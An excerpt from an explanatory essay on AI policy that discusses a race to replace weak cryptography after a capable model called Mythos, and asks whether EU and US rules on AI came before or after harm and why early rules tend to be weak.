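The secret only has to last until engineers replace the weak cryptography. The physicists lacked this advantage, because waiting could not make uranium safe. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing theirs by the middle of 2027. If rivals catch up within the 6 to 18 months that Anthropic expected for Mythos, the two companies have a reasonable chance of finishing first, but many slower organisations do not. Anyone who has already recorded encrypted messages could still read them later, however quickly others change their software.

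### Early, late or mixed?

Every AI rule in the table came after somebody had begun using the technology it covers, so all of them are late by that test. But nearly any rule on a product that improves gradually would fail the test. Developers release a new AI model every few months, and a rule that follows one model may still come before a far more dangerous one.

Some rules on AI have come before harm and others after it. The EU banned sexual deepfakes after they had harmed many people, but it required developers to guard against loss of control before the first known break-in. The American review came after Mythos's capabilities had been demonstrated but before anyone had publicly reported a disaster. All these rules are early if the harm in question is a catastrophe.

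The early rules are also the weaker ones. The United States revoked one, declined to enforce another and made its review voluntary, while the EU's duties on advanced models carried no fines for the first year. Chip controls are the main exception, and they serve a rivalry governments already cared about. This evidence suggests that governments can foresee dangers from AI and address them in law in time, but have been reluctant to place much of a burden on their own leading companies before something goes badly wrong.
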